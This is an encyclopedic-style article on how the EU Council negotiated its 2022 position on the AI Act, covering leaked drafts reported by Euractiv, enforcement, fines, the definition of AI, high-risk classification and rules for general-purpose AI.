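# The EU Council's AI Act negotiations in 2022 as reported by Euractiv

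## The Council's 2022 timetable and Euractiv's reporting of leaked drafts

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The proposal then needed the agreement of the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the Council), where ministers of the member states negotiate and adopt EU laws. The Council worked out its position during 2022, chaired first by France and then by Czechia, and adopted it on 6 December. Its drafts were marked LIMITE, which restricts their circulation. Much of what outsiders learned about them came from the Brussels news site Euractiv, mainly from its reporter Luca Bertuzzi, who wrote from leaked copies.

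The Commission's proposal sorts AI systems by risk. The top tier contains uses the Commission wanted to ban, some with exceptions; Futuribles, a French foresight centre, gives social scoring, behavioural manipulation and biometric identification as examples. The second tier contains high-risk systems, which are either part of products that EU safety law already covers or serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The provider, meaning whoever develops such a system or markets it under its own name, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, done by the provider itself or an outside body, before marketing it. For some other systems, including those that generate deep fakes, the only requirement is to inform people. For the rest, the proposal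 offers voluntary codes of conduct.

### The presidency and the path to ministers

The presidency is the member state that chairs the Council's work for six months. It leads the negotiations and brokers the compromises, but it cannot impose its own policy, as Biometric Update pointed out in *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk* when the Czechs took over. It circulates a redraft, known as a compromise text, collects the other governments' objections, and redrafts again. A determined presidency can speed a law up considerably. PYMNTS, a business news site, gives the example of the EU's crypto-assets regulation, on which France secured a deal with the Parliament on the last day of its term.

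A compromise text goes first to the Telecom Working Party, the group of national officials who discussed the AI Act line by line. When they can make no further progress, Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, clears the text for ministers. The ministers then adopt a general approach, which is the Council's agreed position before it negotiates with the Parliament.

### The drafts from November 2021 to December 2022

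The working party began work on the proposal in spring 2021, under Portugal's presidency. Slovenia then held the presidency and produced the first redraft of the opening articles, and France worked through the rest in parts. The drafts all have the same title, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), so readers have to tell them apart by document number. The table lists the main drafts.

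| Date of text | Number | Contents | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | – | Slovenian partial text: Articles 1–7, Annexes I–III | 30 November 2021, 11 January 2022 |
| 13 January 2022 | 5293/22 | French partial text: Articles 8–15, Annex IV | 18 January |
| 3 February | 5756/22 | French partial text: Articles 16–29 | 10 February |
| 15 June | 10069/22 | Consolidated French text | 17 June |
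| 17 June | WK 8862/2022 | Czech options paper | 5 July |
| 15 July | 11124/22 | Second compromise | 20 July |
| September | 12206/22 and 12549/22 | Third compromise, in two parts | 22 and 29 September |
| 19 October | 13102/22 | Fourth compromise | 25 October, 8 November |
| November | 14336/22 | Final text for Coreper | 18 November |
| 25 November | 14954/22 | The same text, for ministers | 6 December |

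More happened in the French half of the year than the table shows. The French presidency's progress report of 16 May (Council of the EU, 8576/22) listed eleven working party meetings since 11 January, including a joint session with justice and home affairs experts on 7 April. Further partial texts covered everything up to Article 85, and a separate text on general-purpose AI (Council of the EU, 2022, 9029/22) followed in May. France then combined the texts into a consolidated version. The covering note invited delegations to take note of this version and examine the latest changes, but did not ask them to approve the whole text.

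The Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) is dated 17 June, two weeks before Czechia took over the presidency. The six-page paper covers four unresolved matters: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, enforcement, and the exclusion of national security. For each, the Czechs set out numbered options, generally starting with an "option 0" that would leave an existing text unchanged. They asked delegations to state their preferences on 5 July and allowed them to combine options. This gave the presidency a rough idea of where support lay before it redrafted anything.

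The Czech presidency's first draft is called the "second compromise" because the Council counts the Slovenian and French work together as the first. Governments had until 2 September to comment on it. After the third compromise, according to the Council's covering note to the fourth, the presidency narrowed its request for comments to the points that delegations "felt most strongly about" and also dealt with governments individually. Two more meetings and a last round of written comments produced the final version.

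Coreper examined that version on 18 November and agreed unanimously to send it to ministers without changes. The bargaining was effectively over, but ambassadors can only clear a text, and ministers did not adopt the general approach until their meeting on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* nonetheless describes the November agreement as the Council's adoption of its position.

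Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, said that day that the final text "takes into account the key concerns of the member states", as quoted in Euractiv's *EU countries adopt a common position on Artificial Intelligence rulebook*. He spoke of a "delicate balance" between fundamental rights and the uptake of AI, a phrase that also appears in the Council of the EU's press release. Despite the unanimity in November, Germany was not fully satisfied with the text. In a statement to the minutes, which the Council circulated as an addendum to the text, the German government supported the general approach but saw "some need for improvements on certain aspects". It did not specify these aspects but referred to its written comments of 8 November, and said it trusted that the coming talks with the Parliament and the Commission would address them.

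### What Euractiv had, and what others had

Bertuzzi's article on the options paper is a good example of the method. He wrote that Euractiv had obtained the document, quoted from it, and went through the Czech options under each heading before the working party met on 5 July. His account is accurate when compared with the paper. He gave 20 July as the date for the new draft, where the Czechs had written only "before the end of July". He presumably got the date from someone else, since the working party did take up the second compromise that day. He also changed the paper's "some Member States" to "several EU countries" when describing the concern about weak enforcement. He quoted the Czech warning about cost but left out a caution that the AI Act differs in scope and enforcement from recent EU laws with more centralised elements.

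The same pattern held later in the year. Euractiv saw the second compromise in July, and Biometric Update based a story on its report. According to a summary by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *Council of the European Union nears final AI act text* (2022), Euractiv's article on the fourth compromise appeared on 19 October, the day the presidency circulated the text. A version of the article survives as Competition Policy International's *EU Council Nears Common Position On AI Act*. Its points on private, non-professional users and on military and security uses match the presidency's list of changes, and its forecast that ambassadors might approve the text by mid-November was nearly exact.

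Monitaur's *Last-minute changes to EU Council's AI Act text ahead of general approach* (2022) dates Euractiv's report on the final text to 14 November, four days before Coreper met. The main item in Competition Policy International's repost, *EU Council's AI Act Text Gets Last Minute Changes* (2022), was a narrower entry for insurance in the high-risk list. The text that ministers adopted includes this narrower entry.

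Articles published ahead of the meetings described what the presidency had proposed, which a reader could easily mistake for what the governments had agreed. The drafts also reveal little about which governments wanted what, because the covering notes mostly refer to "some" or "many" member states without naming them.

Bertuzzi also interviewed Bartoš for an episode of Euractiv's Tech Brief shortly before the Czech term began. IAPP's *Upcoming Czech presidency prioritizing digital approach* quotes Bartoš as wanting a general approach "during our presidency" on both the AI Act and the Data Act, a separate law on access to data. The options paper sets the same goal for the AI Act and ties it to the telecom ministers' meeting in December.

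Statewatch, a British charity that monitors civil liberties in Europe, also published drafts. It put whole documents online, which were more useful than an article to anyone who wanted to check the wording. It was slower at first. Statewatch (2022) published the 13 January text on 28 January, ten days after the working party had discussed it, and the February text a week after the relevant meeting. It published the consolidated French text a day early. Statewatch expected that draft to go on to Coreper and ministers if officials agreed, but redrafting continued for another five months.

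Agence Europe, a long-established Brussels news agency, covered the negotiations almost meeting by meeting, and some of its reports linked to the drafts. Its *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council clarifies rules for high risk* shows that it had a copy of the February text before officials discussed it. The French policy outlet Contexte published the text on Articles 40 to 52, according to *Council* (2022) from Table.Media, a German publisher of professional briefings. Table.Media also reported on the talks itself, including in *AI regulation* (2022) in February and *AI Act* (2022) in November. Both Agence Europe and Table.Media keep many of their articles behind a login, which may partly explain why trade sites cited Euractiv so often in 2022, even though other newsrooms had some of the same documents.

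### Enforcement on the model of product safety

Enforcement was the largest part of these drafts to cause relatively little dispute. The Commission had modelled the AI Act on EU product-safety law, under which makers of products such as toys or lifts assess them against common standards and national inspectors police the market. The French presidency kept that model but simplified it. In its progress report, it cited complaints that the compliance rules were too complex, and said it had clarified the assessment procedures and made market surveillance easier. It also dropped the requirement for a single national "supervisory authority", so that each government could decide which bodies would handle supervision. On 28 April, the working party examined the articles on the authorities that oversee outside assessors and on monitoring AI systems after sale.

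Under the version ministers adopted, a national market surveillance authority evaluates any system it suspects of posing a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator fails to act, the authority can restrict the system on its national market and must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days for a banned practice. The restriction stands unless one of them objects, in which case the Commission decides whether it was justified within nine months of the notification, or 60 days for a banned practice.

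Some governments doubted that this would work for software. An authority in a small country might lack the staff to examine a complex system sold across the Union, and the French report listed excessive decentralisation among the open issues. The mildest remedy in the Czech options paper would give national authorities EU testing facilities, a shared pool of experts and a fast-track procedure that three member states could trigger. A second would give more work to the AI Board, the proposed committee for coordinating national authorities. The strongest would let the Commission investigate and enforce in exceptional cases, which the Czechs said would have considerable practical and financial implications.

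Governments settled on the milder remedies, which gave national authorities more help but left powers mostly unchanged. The adopted text requires the Commission to designate at least one testing facility and, if the Board requests it, to set up the expert pool. Member states may have to pay for the pool's services. The fourth compromise had changed "may" to "shall" in the provision on setting up the pool. The Council's summary of the final text mentions neither the fast-track procedure nor direct investigation by the Commission.

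The Board's membership changed during the negotiations. France wanted it to include independent experts alongside the member states' representatives. The Czech presidency removed the experts in July and gave them a standing subgroup instead, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's*. In the final text, each member state has one representative for a three-year term, renewable once, and one of the representatives chairs the Board. The Commission attends without a vote. The subgroup is open to companies, civil society groups, researchers and representatives of affected people, and may advise on the preparation of secondary rules. The October redraft added support for cross-border investigations to the Board's tasks, particularly where AI systems might create systemic risks.

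### Fines and the date of application

The working party took up penalties on 5 May. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable* reports that France had by then added lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized companies. Under the adopted text, a company can be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. The maximum is €20 million or 4% for breaches of most other duties, and €10 million or 2% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

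Fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped only at a percentage of turnover, at 3%, 2% and 1% respectively. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000 for a banned practice, where the general rule would allow €30 million. In May, Agence Europe had reported a 3% ceiling for small companies at the middle level, so the governments lowered that figure to 2% before November.

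The fourth compromise added four factors for setting a fine, modelled on the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Authorities would have to consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what it did to limit the damage, whether another authority had already fined it for the same conduct under a different law, and any other aggravating or mitigating circumstance, such as profit from the breach. The draft also corrected an oversight in the third text by adding providers of general-purpose AI and breaches of the transparency duties to the list of offences subject to the middle level of fines. Each member state could decide whether to fine its own public bodies.

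France also moved the law's date of application from 24 to 36 months after entry into force, because several governments wanted more time. The Czech texts kept the 36 months. The chapters on authorities and the Board, and the article on fines, would apply after 12 months.

The Council did not keep its general 36-month period in the talks with the Parliament. After the two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023, the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* gave 2026 as the year of application. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the 36 months would have ended in August 2027. WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), from the Austrian chamber of commerce, reports that in June 2026 the Council formally adopted an amendment delaying the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. Stand-alone systems therefore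 get four months more than the governments asked for in 2022.

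## What counts as AI and which systems are high-risk

The definition of an AI system determines whether the AI Act applies to a piece of software. Many governments thought the Commission's definition was too broad, and some thought the same of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. In July 2022 the Czech presidency narrowed the definition and added a test that could exclude a system from the high-risk category even if Annex III listed its use.

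### The definition from draft to draft

The Commission's 2021 proposal covered software that used any technique in its Annex I and produced outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Annex I had three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The third group was very wide, since much ordinary business software searches records or optimises schedules. The Commission could also add techniques to the annex by delegated act.

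In the June options paper from the Council of the EU, the Czechs reported that many governments still found the definition of AI too broad and ambiguous, because it might cover "classical/simple software systems". Neither the Czechs nor Bertuzzi named these governments. The Czechs offered four choices. Governments could return to the Commission's wording, or keep the French draft, which had added the words "learning", "reasoning" and "modelling". They could also limit the definition to machine learning and knowledge-based techniques, or to machine learning alone.

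Slovakia had raised a separate complaint in 2021 about the Commission's power to amend Annex I (Council of the EU, 2021). It cited Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the Commission change only the non-essential parts of a law. Annex I is hard to describe as non-essential, because it determines what the law applies to.

After the July debate, the presidency chose the options with the most support. The new text limited AI to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Agence Europe reported that it kept the basic concepts of the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The text removed Annex I and described the two approaches in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. The Commission kept only the power to specify the approaches' technical details by implementing act.

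This narrowed the definition less than the headlines suggested. The July recital on machine learning included statistical techniques, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation, so most of the old statistical group remained, now as machine learning. Ordinary software fell outside the definition mainly because an AI system now had to "infer" how to reach its objectives. A sentence in recital 6 also excluded systems that only execute rules written by people. That sentence was already in the July draft, which governments received as a form for their comments, though it is sometimes dated to September. The September text from the Council of the EU added logistic regression to the examples of machine learning.

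The completed forms show what individual governments wanted. In the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Italy asked unsuccessfully for the term "AI system or platform". In its comments of 5 September, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Poland asked for the return of "modelling", a clearer separation between knowledge-based systems and neural networks, and the deletion of "generative", which it called "critically misleading". The word "generative" stayed, but modelling returned to recital 6 in October, and the final recitals list neural networks under machine learning.

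In October the presidency also replaced "a certain level" of autonomy with "elements" of autonomy, which the Council of the EU explained as a matter of clarity and precision. Under the wording that ministers adopted in December, an AI system therefore has to meet three conditions:

- It operates with elements of autonomy.
- It infers, from data and inputs supplied by machines or people, how to achieve given objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches.
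- It produces outputs, such as content, predictions or decisions, that influence its environment.

### Three systems under the December wording

Recital 6 excludes a benefits calculator in which officials have written every rule by hand, such as a rule that pays a certain sum to a household with two children and an income below a certain amount. The program works without human involvement and its output affects people's lives, but it infers nothing. Although Annex III lists the assessment of eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use, that entry cannot apply to the calculator because it is not AI.

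Civil society groups objected to this result. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* cited SyRI, a Dutch risk-profiling system that consisted of a spreadsheet and a programming script. The groups feared that such simple but harmful systems would escape the law, and that organisations would have a reason to prefer older software over advanced techniques. Amnesty International (2022) sent the same arguments to the Czech minister for digitalisation in October. The letter asked governments to restore the Commission's broad definition and to avoid the vague term "autonomy". The change to "elements" of autonomy hardly addressed the objection to that term. Autonomy also barely distinguishes AI from other software, since the benefits calculator runs by itself too.

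A credit scorer that uses logistic regression falls on the other side of the line. It estimates the probability *p* that a borrower will default:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × income + *b*₂ × missed payments

The formula is simple, but the software sets the weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ itself by finding the values that best fit the records of past borrowers. The recitals define learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, which is what the software does here. The scorer is therefore an AI system. Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, except where a micro or small company puts its own scorer into service for its own use.

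In its comments of 4 October, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Ireland saw a way around the line using decision trees, which learn from data a series of questions for sorting cases. Companies often train a tree to get a first set of business rules, which an expert adjusts before they are deployed. Ireland wrote that the word "solely" in recital 6 might exclude this practice in principle, but "the legislation could be circumvented". A bank could do much the same with the credit scorer by copying its weights into a points table and presenting the table as the work of its staff. The recital's sentence containing "solely" remained unchanged in the final text.

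An expert system is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose specialists in social law encode two rules: a person who looks after a disabled relative is a carer, and a carer with a low income qualifies for an allowance. An inference engine combines the rules and concludes that a particular applicant qualifies, although nobody wrote a rule about that kind of applicant. Recital 6b of the Council's December text describes this design and names expert systems as an example of a logic- and knowledge-based approach. The system is therefore AI, even though people wrote all its rules. A programmer could put the same two rules into the benefits calculator and get the same answer for every applicant. The legal difference would then depend on how the software was built, but the risk to applicants would be the same.

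### The definition in the 2024 Act

The Council's definition of AI did not last. By July 2023 the Parliament had aligned its definition with the OECD's, while the Council had kept only parts of the OECD's. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*, governments could move towards the Parliament's position, keep their own, or wait for further work at the OECD.

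The 2024 Act follows the OECD's definition of AI. Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. It names no techniques. Most of what remains of the governments' work is in recital 12, which still mentions machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches and still excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined. The definition therefore still excludes the benefits calculator and includes the expert system. Whether it covers the credit scorer is less certain than in 2022, because the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude logistic regression when it is used to speed up or approximate established optimisation methods.

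### Annex III and the June options

Annex III lists uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, essential services and critical infrastructure. The Commission's proposal automatically classified any system intended for a listed use as high-risk, even if it played only a small part in a decision. A program that rejected job applicants and one that only sorted their files could fall under the same entry. Some governments wanted the list to contain only clearly defined uses, each backed by an impact assessment.

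The Czechs proposed two kinds of remedy in June. Governments could delete, add or reword uses on the list, or they could leave the list alone and add another test, for which the Czechs described two designs.

Under one design, providers would assess their own systems against general criteria for significant risk, which the Commission could later specify. Under the other, classification would depend on the system's output. Systems that made fully automated decisions would always be high-risk, while those that provided information to a human decision-maker would be high-risk only if that information could lead to a significant risk or an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights. The Czechs thought the second design would probably be easier for providers and suggested existing guidance on medical software as a starting point. Bertuzzi left this comparison out of his article.

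### The "purely accessory" test

The July draft used the output-based design, under which an Annex III system was high-risk if its output took effect without a human having to validate it, or if the output was more than "purely accessory" to a human's decision. The presidency then dropped the separate condition for automatic effect. Euractiv saw the redraft on 16 September, six days before the working party discussed it, according to its newsletter *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*. The newsletter also described an unofficial American position paper, which supported the added test but warned that it might not fit the EU's medical-device rules.

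Industry welcomed the aim too, in the November 2022 *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence*. On 4 October, Estonia was much more critical in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It agreed that Annex III needed limits and noted that the annex already had some. For example, software that corrects the grammar of a university's acceptance letter would not be covered, because it does not determine who gets in. But Estonia insisted that the Act must cover systems that only advise a human, because these had produced some of the worst fundamental-rights cases to date.

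Estonia also thought the test was unworkable. Whether an output is accessory depends partly on how the user treats it, which the provider doesn't yet know when it has to classify the system. A provider could also use its contracts to limit customers to "purely accessory" use and escape its duties, even if customers relied on the output anyway. Estonia expected providers to interpret the test in different ways and supervisors to struggle with it, and cited four years of experience with the GDPR. It preferred an explicit list of exempt uses that the Commission could update.

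Governments kept the test but reversed its wording. The September draft classed a system as high-risk *if* its output was not purely accessory, while the December text classes an Annex III system as high-risk *unless* its output is purely accessory and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. Estonia had proposed nearly the same wording as a fallback, so that the test would read as a limited exception. The Commission would have had one year after the law's entry into force to specify, by implementing act, when an output is purely accessory.

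Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job and buys software that scores and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20. Annex III covers this tool because it includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Although a human makes the final choice, the tool is high-risk because its ranking determines which applications the human reads. It also profiles people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, and according to recital 32 the results of profiling are not typically accessory.

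If the same provider also sold a module that translates foreign CVs for the recruiter, that module would probably not be classed as high-risk. Recital 32 gives translation "for informative purposes" and document management as examples of outputs that may be purely accessory.

A tool that summarises each CV in five lines without scoring it is harder to classify. The summary hardly matters if the recruiter also reads the full CVs, but a recruiter who reads only the summaries can reject someone because a qualification was left out. The provider sells the same product in both cases, which is the problem Estonia described.

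### The exemption in the 2024 Act

Article 6(3) of the 2024 Act keeps the idea of an exemption but drops the phrase "purely accessory". A system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a human has already completed.
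- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews the result.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers that rely on the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system. This is closer to the explicit list that Estonia wanted, although the conditions describe kinds of task rather than products. The ranking tool is now automatically high-risk, and translation counts as a narrow procedural task. The summarising tool could count as preparatory, but a provider would still have to show that it does not materially influence who gets the job. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems, and the Commission had draft guidelines on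 classification in 2026.

### Insurance, digital infrastructure and changes to the list

Governments added two uses to Annex III outside policing and migration. An earlier draft had dropped insurance, but the October text restored some insurance uses. The Council's final entry covered only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and it exempted small insurers that used their own systems to sell their own products. The 2024 Act kept the entry but not the exemption.

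The other addition was critical digital infrastructure, which joined road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The entry covers only safety components, meaning systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself. The recitals give the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, and exclude components used only for cybersecurity. This entry also remained in the 2024 Act.

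The Council's December text gave the Commission more power over Annex III but less over the definition of AI. The Commission's own proposal had allowed it only to add uses to the annex, which some governments complained about in the spring. The December text also let it remove a use if the use no longer posed significant risks and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission could add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk was at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Estonia objected to one new criterion for this comparison, the likely benefit of the AI system to individuals or society, because "fundamental rights cannot be traded off" for benefits, but the criterion stayed in the text.

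### Lighter requirements for high-risk systems

In January 2022, months before the argument over Annex III peaked, the French presidency of the Council of the EU softened the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. Most of its changes lasted until December. The presidency's text gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are hard to dispute. The Commission had required training data to be complete and free of errors. France added "to the best extent possible", since no large data set is perfect. It also recognised that requirements can conflict, for instance when a developer needs more personal data to check a system for unfairness but privacy rules require less.

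The change to risk management was more serious. The Commission wanted providers to evaluate the risks from a system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". France deleted that step, saying a revised paragraph already covered it, but the revised paragraph refers only to the intended purpose. The provider of the ranking tool might well expect some customers to use it to choose whom to dismiss, but it would no longer have to evaluate that risk under this article. France also limited risk management to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The article on human oversight still referred to foreseeable misuse.

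In January, small companies could replace the prescribed technical documentation with an equivalent only if the authority approved. By December, they could do so unless the authority considered it inappropriate. Some French changes added requirements for providers. For example, instructions for use had to cover the computing resources a system needs and how to collect its logs.

Broad phrases such as "to the best extent possible" leave much of the detail to technical standards. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) argued that the Commission's original proposal would leave much of the real rule-making to private standards bodies, where civil society has little influence. The French redraft did not change the role of these bodies.

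The 2024 Act restored the duty to evaluate foreseeable misuse. It kept the softer wording on data errors and the limit to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce.

### The postponement of 2026

Under the 2024 Act, the high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The technical standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. By 12 February 2026 the Council of the EU had reached its second compromise text. In April, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), the presidency was still asking governments for flexibility on five topics, including the deadline for setting up national test environments for AI.

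The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III requirements were due to apply. The provider of the ranking tool therefore has until 2 December 2027 to comply, and a maker of lifts or toys with built-in high-risk AI has until 2 August 2028.

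## Rules for general-purpose AI

A recruitment tool and its translation module each have a purpose that the provider can state, and the Commission's 2021 proposal relied on such purposes to apply Annex III. Large language models did not fit this scheme because developers sell them for writing, translating, answering questions and many other tasks, and customers decide how to use them.

*Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*, a June 2022 New Statesman article by Williams, gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that Microsoft licensed through its Azure cloud service. Customers could use it to build a chatbot or summarise reports. The Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, so the duties would have fallen on companies that applied a model to a high-risk use. Google wanted to keep it that way. It asked for a separate category of "deployers" and offered to give them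 information, but wanted no further obligations for developers.

### Slovenia's Article 52a

The Slovenian presidency wrote this division into the draft in November 2021. Under Article 52a of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the AI Act. The presidency reasoned that such a system has no intended purpose in the legal sense. But anyone who gave it a regulated purpose became its provider, whether by selling it under their own name, building it into another system or using it for that purpose. For example, an employer who asked a general chatbot to rank job applicants would have had to meet requirements written for software makers. The same rule applied to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change.

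Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that the Slovenian text "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers". She doubted that these companies had the legal or practical means to inspect a model, let alone fix it.

### France's Articles 4a to 4c

The French presidency deleted Article 52a in May 2022 and gave developers duties of their own. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) defines a general-purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. The definition includes open-source systems. The earlier Slovenian recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), described systems "able to perform" such functions. The French wording therefore gave developers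 some influence over whether their products counted as general-purpose AI.

Under Article 4a, general-purpose AI systems had to meet only the duties in Article 4b, along with the Act's bans and transparency rules. The Article 4b duties applied even if the developer supplied only a pre-trained model and the customer fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on its own data.

Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Almost any capable language model can screen job applicants, so this took in most of the category. These systems had to meet the high-risk requirements on:

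- risk management (Article 9)
- training data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- instructions for use (most of Article 13)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)

France left out the requirements on logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). Edwards thought oversight would be extremely difficult for developers, who would have to ensure that a customer could step in when the system went wrong. But she added that customers could not do much on their own either.

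Developers would assess their own systems and could skip one step of the normal self-assessment, the check of the provider's quality management system. They would have to monitor their systems after sale and keep the technical documentation for ten years. They would also have to give companies that built high-risk systems on their products the information needed to comply, while preserving trade secrets "as appropriate".

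Article 4c released a developer from all these duties if its instructions explicitly excluded high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith and did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to think the system might be misused. A developer that learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse had to act against them. A change to Article 55a exempted small and medium-sized firms from Article 4b, however widely customers used their systems.

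Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, called the French text a "welcome improvement". He still objected to the partial list of requirements, the self-assessment and the exemption for smaller firms.

### The Czech implementing act

On 23 September, the Czech presidency proposed that the requirements not apply directly to general-purpose AI. Under the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), the Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adapt them in an implementing act, a secondary rule that sets uniform conditions for applying a law. According to the covering note, a detailed impact assessment would come first, but Article 4b did not require one.

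The same draft replaced the French list with the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, which restored logging and human oversight. Developers faced more requirements, but the Commission could soften any of them.

The Czechs also tightened the exceptions. To qualify, a developer now had to exclude "all" high-risk uses. The French text had said "any", which might have allowed a developer to exclude only one or two. Large companies could no longer use the exemption for smaller firms by working through partner or linked enterprises. The Czech text also dropped the reference to statistical trends and required developers to take "necessary and proportionate" measures against any misuse they learned of.

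In October, the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022) added breaches of the general-purpose AI rules to the offences subject to the middle level of fines. This only closed a gap the presidency had left in September, when it rewrote the article on fines as a list of specific offences. The October draft also allowed developers of general-purpose AI to join regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by national authorities, and to sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

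The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), which ministers adopted in December, postponed more duties than the September draft had, by making self-assessment, post-market monitoring and several others depend on the implementing act. Open Future nonetheless reported that the provisions had not changed since September.

The postponement might have mattered little if the Commission had met its deadline, since the Act as a whole would not apply until 36 months after its entry into force. But if the Commission had been late, or had never agreed on a text with the governments, developers would have had few obligations beyond the duty to inform and cooperate with their customers. The covering note presented the governments' role as an advantage, because they would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied.

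### A language model in a recruitment tool

Suppose a large company develops a language model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm with 30 employees fine-tunes the model on old job applications and sells the result to an employer as a tool that ranks applicants. In every draft, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the requirements, and the employer is the user. The drafts differ in how they treat the model's developer.

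| Draft | What the developer owes | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian, November 2021 | Nothing | – |
| French, May 2022 | Five sets of requirements, self-assessment, and information for the software firm | The developer excludes high-risk uses in good faith, or is a small or medium-sized firm |
| Czech, September 2022 | Self-assessment and information; all high-risk requirements, as adapted, once the implementing act applies | The same, but the developer must exclude all high-risk uses |
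| Adopted, December 2022 | Information; the requirements and self-assessment once the implementing act applies | As in September |

Under the Slovenian draft, the software firm would have had to document training data it had never seen. The French draft would have given it a right to information from the developer, but only if Article 4b applied. If the developer's terms validly excluded high-risk uses, the firm would have lost that right and been in roughly the same position as under the Slovenian draft, except that it would also have been using the model against the developer's instructions.

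The developer could not safely rely on such terms if its sales staff knew what the firm was building, because it would then have reason to expect the misuse and the exclusion would fail. If it found out later, it would have to take measures, such as cutting off the firm's access.

Mozilla's *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI systems* (2022) uses a similar case, in which an employer fine-tunes a model to summarise applicants' writing samples. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, treats this as plainly high-risk, although the "purely accessory" test made that uncertain. Either way, as Mozilla points out, the employer cannot describe the data behind the original model, and the developer cannot properly test the fine-tuned model because it does not know how the employer will use the summaries and has no access to the fine-tuning data.

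### The arguments over developers' duties

On 27 September, two days before officials discussed the Czech change, ten industry associations led by the software trade group BSA (2022) asked the EU institutions to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They said that including it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, impose "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow the adoption of AI. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope, another trade association, had made a similar case against the French text in June. She said that most customers would never use these systems for anything high-risk, and cited estimates that assessing a single AI product would cost €100,000 to €300,000.

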